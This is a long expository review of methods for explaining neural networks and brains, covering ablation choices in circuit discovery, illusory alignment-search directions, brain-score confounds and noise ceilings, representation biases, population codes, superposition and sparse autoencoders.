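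The choice of ablation can determine which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. The connection counts as part of the circuit if researchers ablate it by setting it to zero, because the program then fails, but not if they replace its value with the one from another text, because nothing changes. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit because they used the second kind of ablation, while the reference circuit assumed the first. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

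Researchers therefore have to decide what the circuit is supposed to explain. Setting activations to zero is better if the explanation should include how GPT-2 predicts that a name comes next, and mean ablation is better if it should cover only the choice between the two names.

Researchers also have to choose which sentences to test a circuit on, and a small change in wording can affect the faithfulness score even when the task, the model and the circuit stay the same. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 using different versions of the task. A circuit found on sentences in which the indirect object comes first had a faithfulness score of −0.12 on such sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the names in the other order.

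### Dormant pathways

Alignment search looks for directions instead of whole heads, which creates another problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that outputs its input x unchanged. Its three hidden units and output are

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

Only the third unit carries the input's effect to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

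Suppose a researcher patches along the direction halfway between the first two units, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source. The hidden units for the base are (1, 0, 1). The source's first unit is higher by 4, and the patch splits this difference equally between the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same output the network gives for the source. But the network normally sends nothing through the second unit, so the patch has opened a new route from input to output.

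Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used alignment search to find one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Each direction encodes which of the two names comes first. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 percent means that the average preference reversed.

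| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations there | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

For the MLP, the disconnected part is the part that the output weights ignore. It cannot influence the model on its own, but removing it eliminates most of the effect, as in the small network. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues treated the part that the main name mover heads cannot read as disconnected, and removing it made little difference. They conclude that alignment search found a faithful direction in the residual stream and an illusory one in the MLP.

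The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit has about the same effect as an intervention along one direction in an MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of this direction, the effect nearly disappeared. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a new route, even in a layer that does not store the fact.

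Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply, arguing that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would find reasonable. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if the small network's three hidden units are rotated, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and the other two become a disconnected and dormant pair. The mathematics does not determine which description is right. They respond that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP with the residual stream, which are separate components. Their case is stronger for GPT-2 than for the small network, but it depends on treating the transformer's components as the natural units of explanation.

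Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a test that does not require researchers to decide which directions are dormant. If Δ is the difference between the source and base activations and w is the output's sensitivity to each activation, the effect of a patch is approximately w·Δ. Splitting Δ into a learned part and a remainder at right angles to it gives

effect of whole ≈ effect of part + effect of remainder

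A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction. The whole layer 8 MLP had an effect of −8 percent, while the learned direction within it had an effect of 46.7 percent, so the rest of the MLP would have to contribute about −55 percent.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most such excesses to how researchers train alignment search. The usual objective rewards ever larger effects, so the search selects directions whose effect the rest of the state counteracts. On a film-review task, they patched the last state before the output, where patching everything has exactly the effect of changing the input. Directions from alignment search had 2.0 to 4.8 times this effect in six small models. When they trained the search to match the effect of changing the input instead of exceeding it, most of the excess disappeared. This suggests that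 even the "faithful" direction in the residual stream, which had an effect of 140.7 percent against 123.6 percent for the whole stream, partly reflects its training objective. It also weakens the case for ranking methods by the size of their effects, as CausalGym does.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Alignment search limits researchers to rotations of a layer's activations. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may instead use any reversible function to translate activations into variables, almost any network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for it. The proof requires that the network be large enough for the algorithm to fit and that its layers preserve nearly all the information they receive. In experiments, they matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task to language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

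An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how a translation can add a step that the system never carries out. The task is again to compare two pairs of objects, with the answer "true" if both match or neither does. Suppose a system stores whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without checking the second pair separately. The second pair matches exactly when the stored result for the first pair is the same as the final answer, so a translation can define "the second pair matches" as a variable using those two values. The system then counts as implementing the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results. But to change this algorithm's judgment of the first pair alone, a researcher has to replace not only a stored value but also the rule that computes the system's final answer.

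Geiger and colleagues accept that the system implements the algorithm, because the translation lets researchers control the system exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after more training, as well as explain the behavior they have already observed. If a child passes the test with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also pass with arrows pointing up and down. A complicated translation fitted to shapes and faces gives little reason to expect success with arrows.

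This makes generalization the test of an explanation, and some evidence suggests that algorithms found with simple translations do generalize. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues used linear translations to locate variables and could then predict whether a model would answer correctly on new versions of a task, such as the price-limit task with prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues also point out that the complicated translations in Sutter and colleagues' proof can be very hard to learn in practice, though better training methods might remove this obstacle. Networks also may not store everything linearly. Small recurrent networks can learn representations that no linear translation captures, although Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

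### Several explanations of one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, showed that explanations may not be unique even without unrestricted translations. The study used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behavior, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. When the search started from an algorithm instead, several incompatible algorithms could pass the causal tests, and the same algorithm could fit different parts of the network. Larger networks have more parts and so more possible matches, too many for anyone to check them all.

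Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond by asking the easier question of whether two networks share an interpretation, which they test without specifying what it is. They regard two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a variant's representations are more similar to those of its original or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer to each about half the time, giving a score, called congruity, near 1. If the variant is always closer to its original, congruity is 0.

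Sun and Toneva first tried the method on transformers built to detect whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the six hand-written algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. On the indirect-object task, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. A few pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why.

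If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a larger one with the same interpretation. But to make the variants, they must already know which components lie outside the circuit, and the answer depends on which ablation they use. The method also cannot determine which of several matching algorithms correctly describes both networks.

### What a successful intervention supports

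A successful interchange intervention shows only that, on the inputs tested and with the chosen translation, setting part of the network to certain values changes the output as the algorithm predicts. This is enough for a researcher who wants to control the network on similar inputs. To claim that the network itself works this way, the researcher also needs evidence that the intervention did not create the effect. The researcher can compare the result with those from patching the whole state at the same place and from running the search on a network with random weights.

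The most promising way to reduce the number of competing explanations is to require the translation to work on new kinds of input without further fitting. In Wu and colleagues' price-limit experiments, the variables in Alpaca passed such a test, but the apparent match in a model with random weights did not. Limiting translations to simple functions also helps, because a simple function is less able to carry out the algorithm itself. Neither requirement guarantees a single explanation, since two algorithms could still make the same predictions for every intervention that researchers allow. Researchers could then treat the two as one explanation or look for an input on which they differ.

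Researchers can also use an explanation to choose new inputs to test. According to the indirect-object circuit, GPT-2 finds the right name by discarding the one that occurs twice, so it should make more mistakes if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent for the usual sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence does not by itself cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the model does with them.

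## Does predicting responses amount to understanding?

Wang and colleagues started from an explanation of GPT-2 and used it to predict mistakes, whereas researchers who fit encoding models to brain recordings get accurate predictions first and then have to decide whether these explain anything. Schrimpf and colleagues regard the network that best emulates the brain as the best current understanding of it. Serre and Pavlick (2025) disagree in *From Prediction to Understanding*. They point out that Ptolemy's epicycles, circles that move along other circles, accurately predicted the planets' motion although the theory behind them was false. They also cite neural networks trained on orbits simulated with Newton's laws. These networks predicted orbits very accurately but failed on related physics tasks, so they had apparently not learned the laws.

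These examples show that a good predictor can be a bad explanation, but not how often this happens in neuroscience. One way to find out is to apply neuroscientists' methods to a system that people already understand.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, as if it were a brain. Engineers know exactly how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording asked whether standard analyses of brain data would lead to this description. They analyzed a simulation of all 3,510 transistors as the chip started up three video games, and treated each game as a behavior.

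They treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a neural "spike" and ran seven analyses, including Granger causality and matrix factorization. Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another region's activity. Matrix factorization describes the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of a few patterns.

| Analysis | Result | What the analysis missed |
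|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram | Several "types" of transistor, grouped by their connections | The chip has only one physical type |
| Removing single transistors | Some are necessary for only one game | They perform simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game |
| Tuning curves | A few transistors respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | They are not directly related to that brightness |
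| Joint activity of 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | The function of the coordinated activity |
| Average activity of regions | Rhythms that differ between regions, as in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality | Registers affect the accumulator, which is correct | In one game, the accumulator's effect on the registers |
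| Matrix factorization | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

Removing a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The remaining transistors mattered for only one or two games, so a researcher could have reported finding a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording suggest that researchers would learn more from such experiments if the chip repeated a single operation, but neuroscientists can rarely find a behavior that depends on only one function of the brain.

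None of the seven analyses resembles the work of Yamins and colleagues, who trained a network on a task that the brain performs, so the study does not test that approach directly. The simulation is a harder problem for predictive modelers. It reproduces the state of every transistor, so it is a perfect model by a purely predictive standard, yet it contains no description of instructions or registers. A defender could reply, in line with Cao and Yamins, that researchers understand a model by knowing the task, architecture and learning process that shaped it. That reply is reasonable, but it makes a high predictive score only part of the explanation.

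Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing too readily from a chip to a brain, which is noisier, works in parallel and has far more connections per unit. They add that the chip should be easier to analyze, because it is small and deterministic and researchers can manipulate any part of it.

### Artificial networks as a test case

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed using trained networks instead. Researchers can observe and change everything in a trained network, as they can in the chip, but the network is much more like a brain. Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance which algorithm the network uses, because researchers who already know the answer may let it guide them and then credit the method with finding it.

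When the right answer isn't known, a method is judged by whether its results lead to successful experiments. Lindsay proposes four grades. A method gets the lowest grade if its results can't be interpreted, the second if they offer some intuition but nothing to act on, the third if they suggest a specific experiment, and the highest if that experiment confirms them.

For example, a network might classify handwritten digits in noisy images. Researchers could look for activity patterns that vary with the digit and others that vary with the type of noise. If they find both, they can remove the noise-related patterns. If the network then classifies digits better, the method gets the highest grade. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and publish the failures too. Some methods, such as analyses of brain rhythms, would be hard to test this way because most artificial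 networks have no such rhythms.

Lindsay also cites earlier work on recurrent networks, which found that the geometry of the networks' representations depended partly on properties unrelated to their function. Certain features of the networks' dynamics reflected the computation more consistently.

### Confounds in brain scores

A language model's activations can predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with how people understand language. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment later, so any features that change slowly may predict it. Activations also carry information about simple properties such as word frequency. *What are large language models mapping to in the brain?* (Feghhi et al., 2024) argues against relying too heavily on brain scores.

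Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set four requirements for claiming that a language model and a brain are aligned:

1. The model's features must predict new brain data better than simple baselines and better than the best of several "severe controls". These include random features with the same number of dimensions and the model's own features shifted in time.
2. The model must relate to the various recording sites in the same pattern as the sites relate to one another.
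3. Removing a property such as surprisal from the features must mainly harm predictions of the matching brain responses.
4. The evidence must approach the level of agreement between brain recordings.

Jia applied these requirements to three main sets of recordings and six language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. None of the 146 integrated comparisons met any of the requirements, and the controls explained every apparent success. Under a looser standard that only required beating the simple baselines, 196 of 414 comparisons of predictive scores would have passed, but none of these also beat the best severe control.

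Jia checked that it was possible to pass the test. An artificial signal added to simulated data met all four requirements. Jia also replaced the language model with brain recordings. In one dataset, recordings from different runs passed on all nine summary measures of the second and fourth requirements, but in another, recordings from different people passed on none.

Jia rightly limits the conclusion to the models and data analyzed. One dataset supplied 134 of the 146 comparisons. Only 35 of the 414 predictive scores were above zero, so in most cases the controls had no successful prediction to explain. The study therefore provides little evidence about why other researchers obtained high scores. The brain recordings used as a check were also not tested on the first or third requirement. Jia acknowledges that severe controls can remove some genuine language-related information. For example,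 one control permuted the labels of the model's layers, and its features presumably still carried information about the text.

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found evidence for the opposite view using brain scans of six people who each read 243 sentences. Parra fitted encoding models to predict the scans from the activations of networks trained on text and of three similar networks trained on protein sequences. All of these networks had learned to fill in missing items. The protein networks scored at most 0.03, while the weakest text network scored 0.23. A transformer's architecture and training objective are therefore not enough to produce the match between activations and brain responses.

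However, this control does not rule out simple confounds. A network trained on proteins has learned nothing about English, including which words are common, and Parra did not compare the scores with those of simple features such as word frequency or sentence length. Parra also found that scores fell by up to 0.4 when the text models received no information about word positions. The drop could mean that word order matters for the match, but removing position information also gives the models inputs unlike any in their training, which might make their activations less informative in general.

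### How far to trust a noise ceiling

Underestimating the noise ceiling makes a model look better than it is. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, found that common methods underestimate the ceiling in some settings. Martin Schrimpf, who led the work on Brain-Score, is one of the paper's senior authors.

The problem arises when repeated measurements are not true repetitions, above all when they come from different people. A common method correlates one person's responses with the average of everyone else's. But people's brains differ in anatomy and organization, so the same site may combine the same underlying signals in different proportions. With many people and long recordings, the estimate approaches

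true ceiling × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the person's proportions and the average ones. If the true ceiling is 0.50 and cos θ is 0.8, the estimate is 0.40. A model with a raw score of 0.30 then appears to reach 75 percent of the ceiling when it has reached only 60 percent. Adding more people does not remove this error.

Schrimpf and colleagues estimated the ceiling differently in their 2021 study of language models, by predicting one person's responses from those of others and extrapolating to an unlimited number of people. Maier and colleagues show that this method can underestimate the ceiling too, partly because it assumes that the predictions soon stop improving as more people are added. They suggest that this may be why published scores often exceed their ceilings. This possible underestimate is also a reason to doubt that a large GPT-2 explained nearly all the explainable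 variance in the 2021 sentence-reading data, although Maier and colleagues did not examine language data.

Ceilings are more reliable when one person sees the same stimuli many times under the same conditions. When only a lower bound is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the normalized one, which is 0.30 to 0.75 in the example. Errors in the ceiling mostly affect claims about how much remains to be explained. They have less effect on the ranking of models tested on the same data, because researchers divide all the scores by the same estimates.

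The ceiling also depends on which signals a researcher wants to explain. Maier and colleagues count everything reproducible in one person's responses. A researcher interested only in what brains have in common should leave out signals peculiar to individuals, and the true ceiling would then be lower.

### Easy features can hide hard ones

Even with a correct ceiling and good controls, a score depends on how much of the response variance a model explains. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that explained variance can be a poor guide to what a network computes.

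They trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones to report two features:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to report an easy feature and a hard feature of lists of inputs. The easy feature copies one input, and the hard one is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1. The network learned to report both perfectly on new lists. Both features have the same role in the last layer before the output, since the network only has to read them out. Yet the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in this layer and the hard feature about 5 percent.

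A simplified case shows how this makes both regression and RSA misleading. Let e and h be an easy and a hard feature, each either 1 or −1, and let a layer's two units output 3e and h. The sign of each unit's output gives the value of its feature, so the next layer can read both perfectly. The units' variances are 9 and 1, so a regression that uses only e explains 90 percent of the layer's variance but misses half of what the network computes.

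For RSA, compare this network with one that outputs only 3e and another that outputs only h. The distances between their responses to two inputs are:

| Inputs differ in | Both features | Easy feature only | Hard feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy feature | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard feature | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Both | 6.3 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

With one input for each of the four combinations of e and h, two pairs of inputs differ only in e, two only in h, and two in both. The distances in the first network correlate at 0.998 with those in the easy-only network and at −0.44 with those in the hard-only network. RSA would suggest that the first network computes only the easy feature.

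Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. A network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on several hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easy tasks than like each other.

The researchers identified two causes of the gap in variance between easy and hard features. One is that networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier tend to take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways. To decide whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, for example, it can check that at least one is 1 but not both, or it can check for each of the two acceptable combinations separately. These methods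 give the same answer but produce different activations. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every way of representing its inputs, the gap disappeared.

The network used the weak signal. Shifting the activations along the direction for the hard feature changed the network's outputs for that feature but not for the easy one, and it took smaller shifts than the easy feature did. But the bias does not always favor easy features. In one experiment, a common type of vision network represented shape more strongly than color, although color was easier to learn. In general, the variance a feature explains can overstate or understate its importance to the computation.

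Encrypted computation is an extreme case. Suppose someone encrypts 3 and 4 by adding the secret keys 8 and 5 and keeping only the last digit, which gives 1 and 9. A computer that does not know the keys can add 1 and 9 and keep the last digit, 0. Subtracting both keys from 0, with 9 following 0 when counting down, gives 7, the correct sum. Lampinen and colleagues discuss homomorphic encryption, a more powerful technique that allows any computation on encrypted data. A system using this technique could compute with grammatical number at every step without containing grammatical number in a form that a linear method could decode. Such computation is generally too slow for practical use, which may be one reason brains and trained networks have simpler representations.

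If representations can differ this much from the computation, it is surprising that networks and brains often match. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that all these systems may share the easiest features, which dominate every comparison. They also suggest that the demands of efficient computation and learning may really push the systems toward similar solutions, as Cao and Yamins argue. A high score is consistent with both explanations, so it can't be used to choose between them.

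### Regression or RSA?

Switching methods does not reliably solve the problem. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often regression and RSA identify the model known to be correct. They simulated responses to 200 stimuli with 20 features each, then created a rival model by replacing five of the features.

When the response was a weighted sum of the features, regression chose the right model 94.2 percent of the time and RSA 91.6 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the response depended in a nonlinear way on the geometry of the features, RSA did better, with 99.0 percent against 95.9 for regression. But RSA's accuracy fell to 83.4 percent when it used Euclidean distance instead of a distance based on correlation. RSA was also more sensitive to irrelevant features. Making these strongly correlated with each other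 lowered its accuracy from 91.6 to 76.1 percent in the weighted-sum case but barely affected regression.

A better fit did not necessarily help to choose between models. In simulated brain scans with little noise, learning a separate weight for each feature raised the right model's correlation with the data from 0.37 to 0.62 and the rival's from 0.33 to 0.59. With more noise, comparisons using learned weights identified the right model 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 75.0 percent without them. Researchers who report only that their favored model fits well therefore omit the more important comparison with rival models.

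### Evidence that would favor each side

Predictive modelers can accept much of this criticism and improve their tests. Besides stronger controls, some propose testing whether a model matches a brain as closely as brains match each other. *Brain-model evaluations need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather et al., 2025) calls for applying such a standard to representations as well as behavior. This allows for individual differences, but a model could pass while lacking part of the computation. In one experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, networks trained on easy tasks matched networks trained on hard tasks better than the hard-task networks matched each other, yet the easy-task networks could not do the hard tasks.

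Correct predictions about new kinds of stimuli are less likely to be accidental. Serre and Pavlick describe a model of the mouse visual cortex that accurately predicted responses to new kinds of stimuli and responses in different animals. It also captured information about the types of neurons and their connections. They regard this as partial agreement with anatomy, but think it still does not reveal how the circuits compute.

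The most demanding test would be to stimulate or silence part of a brain and compare the result with the effect of the same change in the model. Jia and Parra removed information only from the models. If a network chosen for its high score correctly predicted the effects of many such interventions on the brain without further fitting, it would be hard to deny that it captures some of the mechanism, even if nobody could write down its algorithm.

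The case for mechanism would be stronger if two models predicted ordinary recordings equally well but disagreed about what happens when part of the brain is silenced. At least one would be wrong, and we could not have told this from its score. The evidence would be stronger still if a short account of a circuit predicted the outcome correctly and the best-scoring network did not. Lampinen and colleagues have shown that artificial networks can perform different computations with similar representations, but it is unknown whether brains have the same biases.

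## Single neurons or distributed patterns as the unit of explanation

Encoding models and RSA use all of a layer's activations together, so researchers cannot tell from a high score whether a handful of units or thousands account for it. Researchers have to divide a network into parts to explain how it works, and their choice of parts limits the explanations they can give.

Suppose two neurons carry two properties of a sentence's subject. Let n be 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and let a be 1 for a living thing and −1 for an object. The neurons output

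h₁ = n + a

h₂ = n − a

The activations are then (0, 2) for "keys", (−2, 0) for "key", (2, 0) for "boys" and (0, −2) for "boy". The first neuron alone seems to represent an odd category, since it is highest for several living things and lowest for a single object. But the sum of the two activations depends only on number, and their difference only on whether the subject is alive. Ablating the second neuron on "keys" gives (0, 0), which destroys both properties. Reversing the sign of the sum while keeping the difference gives (−2, 0), the activations for "key". A researcher who describes one neuron at a time would miss that the network stores number separately from whether the subject is alive.

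### From the neuron doctrine to population codes

The physiologist Horace Barlow argued for single neurons in a 1972 paper proposing a "neuron doctrine" for psychology. He suggested that a perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of the brain's many high-level neurons, each of which signals something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Skeptics called the extreme version a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Later recordings from people found cells surprisingly close to this. Serre and Pavlick mention "concept cells" in the medial temporal lobe that respond selectively to the Sydney Opera House or to the actress Jennifer Aniston. But researchers can show a patient only a small sample of people and places, so they cannot tell whether such a cell responds to one person or to dozens.

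Other neurons are hard to interpret alone. In 1986, Georgopoulos and colleagues showed that cells in a monkey's motor cortex each fire most for one direction of arm movement and gradually less for others, roughly following a cosine. If a cell fires most for upward movement, its firing changes equally for movements 45 degrees to the left and right of vertical, by about 71 percent of its maximum change. Adding a second cell that fires most for rightward movement distinguishes them, because its firing rises for the movement to the right and falls for the one to the left. Neuroscientists call this joint encoding a population code.

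Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to combinations of task variables. Such neurons look untidy, but they can make information easier to use. Suppose one neuron outputs a, which is 1 when a monkey sees a certain object and 0 otherwise, and another outputs b, which is 1 during one of two tasks. No weighted sum of a and b alone can pick out the cases in which exactly one of them is 1. A third neuron that fires only when both are 1 makes this possible:

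s = a + b − 2ab

The researchers used recordings from monkeys performing a memory task. After removing individual neurons' selectivity for the task variables, they could still decode those variables from the population. Hu and colleagues cite this result as evidence that searching for selective neurons can miss how a system organizes information. The monkeys' neural activity had fewer dimensions when they made mistakes, which suggests that neurons' mixed responses to task variables help with the task.

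### Sentiment, snow and doors

Artificial networks also have units like concept cells. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels for sentiment. A threshold on one unit's activation classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 92.9 percent for a classifier that used all the units. Fixing this "sentiment neuron" at a high or low value while the network generated text made its reviews positive or negative. The unit is enough to decode and control sentiment, although other units may also represent it.

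In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) compared the responses of the 512 units in one layer of a scene-recognition network with labeled regions of images, and found units that detect things such as snow and mountains. They then measured how well the network could distinguish ski resorts from other scenes, a task on which guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

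| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4 |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0 |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 |

They also studied a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off units that matched trees removed the trees and revealed plausible buildings behind them. Switching on door units added doors to walls but not to the sky, so the effect depended on what the rest of the network was doing.

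These experiments favor small groups of neurons over both single neurons and whole layers. They also suggest that neurons are better places to look than arbitrary directions. In an earlier 2017 study, Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's activations at random and found that far fewer directions then matched a recognizable concept, although a rotation loses no information. A likely reason is that the network applies its nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative values with zero, to each neuron separately.

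### Selective neurons and important neurons

A neuron that responds strongly to one class of images is easy to describe, but it may not matter much to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured neuron selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average for all the others. With averages of 0.9 and 0.1, selectivity is 0.8. They ablated units in several image-recognition networks and found that selectivity was a poor predictor of how much the network's performance suffered. They concluded that researchers who focus on easily described neurons may be studying the wrong ones.

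Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed the result for overall accuracy but also measured accuracy on each class. Ablating one unit could badly damage a few classes, and selectivity predicted this damage well. If a network recognizes 1,000 classes equally often, a loss of 30 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.03 points. Likewise, in Bau and colleagues' ski-resort experiment, removing the 20 most important units brought accuracy on ski resorts close to chance but reduced accuracy over all scenes only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent.

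The reply weakens the case against selective neurons but does not re-establish selectivity as evidence of importance. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty, who is also one of Hu's co-authors, as further evidence that selectivity poorly predicts a neuron's importance to a task.

Researchers studying language models often use a probe to rank neurons by how much they reveal about a grammatical property, then test the ranking by giving the same probe only the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this test confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, since a good probe can succeed with badly chosen neurons. They also changed the activations of the selected neurons and found that the neurons that best encode a property are not necessarily the ones the model uses.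 For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, Lakretz and colleagues found two units that store grammatical number over long distances.

### Three features in two neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to things that seem unrelated, such as the cat faces and fronts of cars that Olah and colleagues reported. Superposition would explain such neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to represent three features, say law, cooking and baseball. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

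law = (1, 0)

cooking = (−0.5, 0.87)

baseball = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about law produces the activations (1, 0). To read out a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by the feature's direction, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The total is 1 for law and −0.5 for each of the other two features, so they read as 0. Two neurons can therefore represent the three features without error if only one feature is active at a time. If a text is about both law and cooking, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two features reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active.

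Superposition works best when features are rarely active. If each of three features is active in 1 percent of texts, independently of the others, only about 1 percent of the texts with any of them contain more than one. However, each neuron helps represent several unrelated topics.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This shows that small networks can learn superposition, but not that language models do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact, and points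 out that polysemantic neurons can have other causes.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, researchers need to recover the features from the mixture. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this by learning a dictionary with more features than the layer has neurons. It takes an activation vector x, computes the strength of each feature, and rebuilds the vector from the dictionary:

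f = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and f lists the features' strengths, most of which should be zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c on a large collection of activations to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers usually keep the columns of D at a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller. Afterward, they describe each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

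The penalty favors short descriptions of activations, but the features in those descriptions are not always the ones the network uses. In the example above, a text about law and cooking has the activations (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with the three original directions needs two features of strength 1 to represent them, for a penalty of 2λ. But the vector (0.5, 0.87) has length 1, so a larger dictionary can represent it with a fourth feature, "food law", for a penalty of only λ. If such texts are common, training will tend to add this feature even if the network only combines its law and cooking features.

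Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found this kind of ambiguity in real dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary directions of the first. A feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and others. They also moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some were redundant with existing features, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Since larger dictionaries contain compound features, Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size to suit the task. According to Hu and colleagues, a 2026 study found that separately trained autoencoders often disagree on individual features but agree on the subspaces those features occupy. The subspaces may therefore be a more reliable unit than the features.

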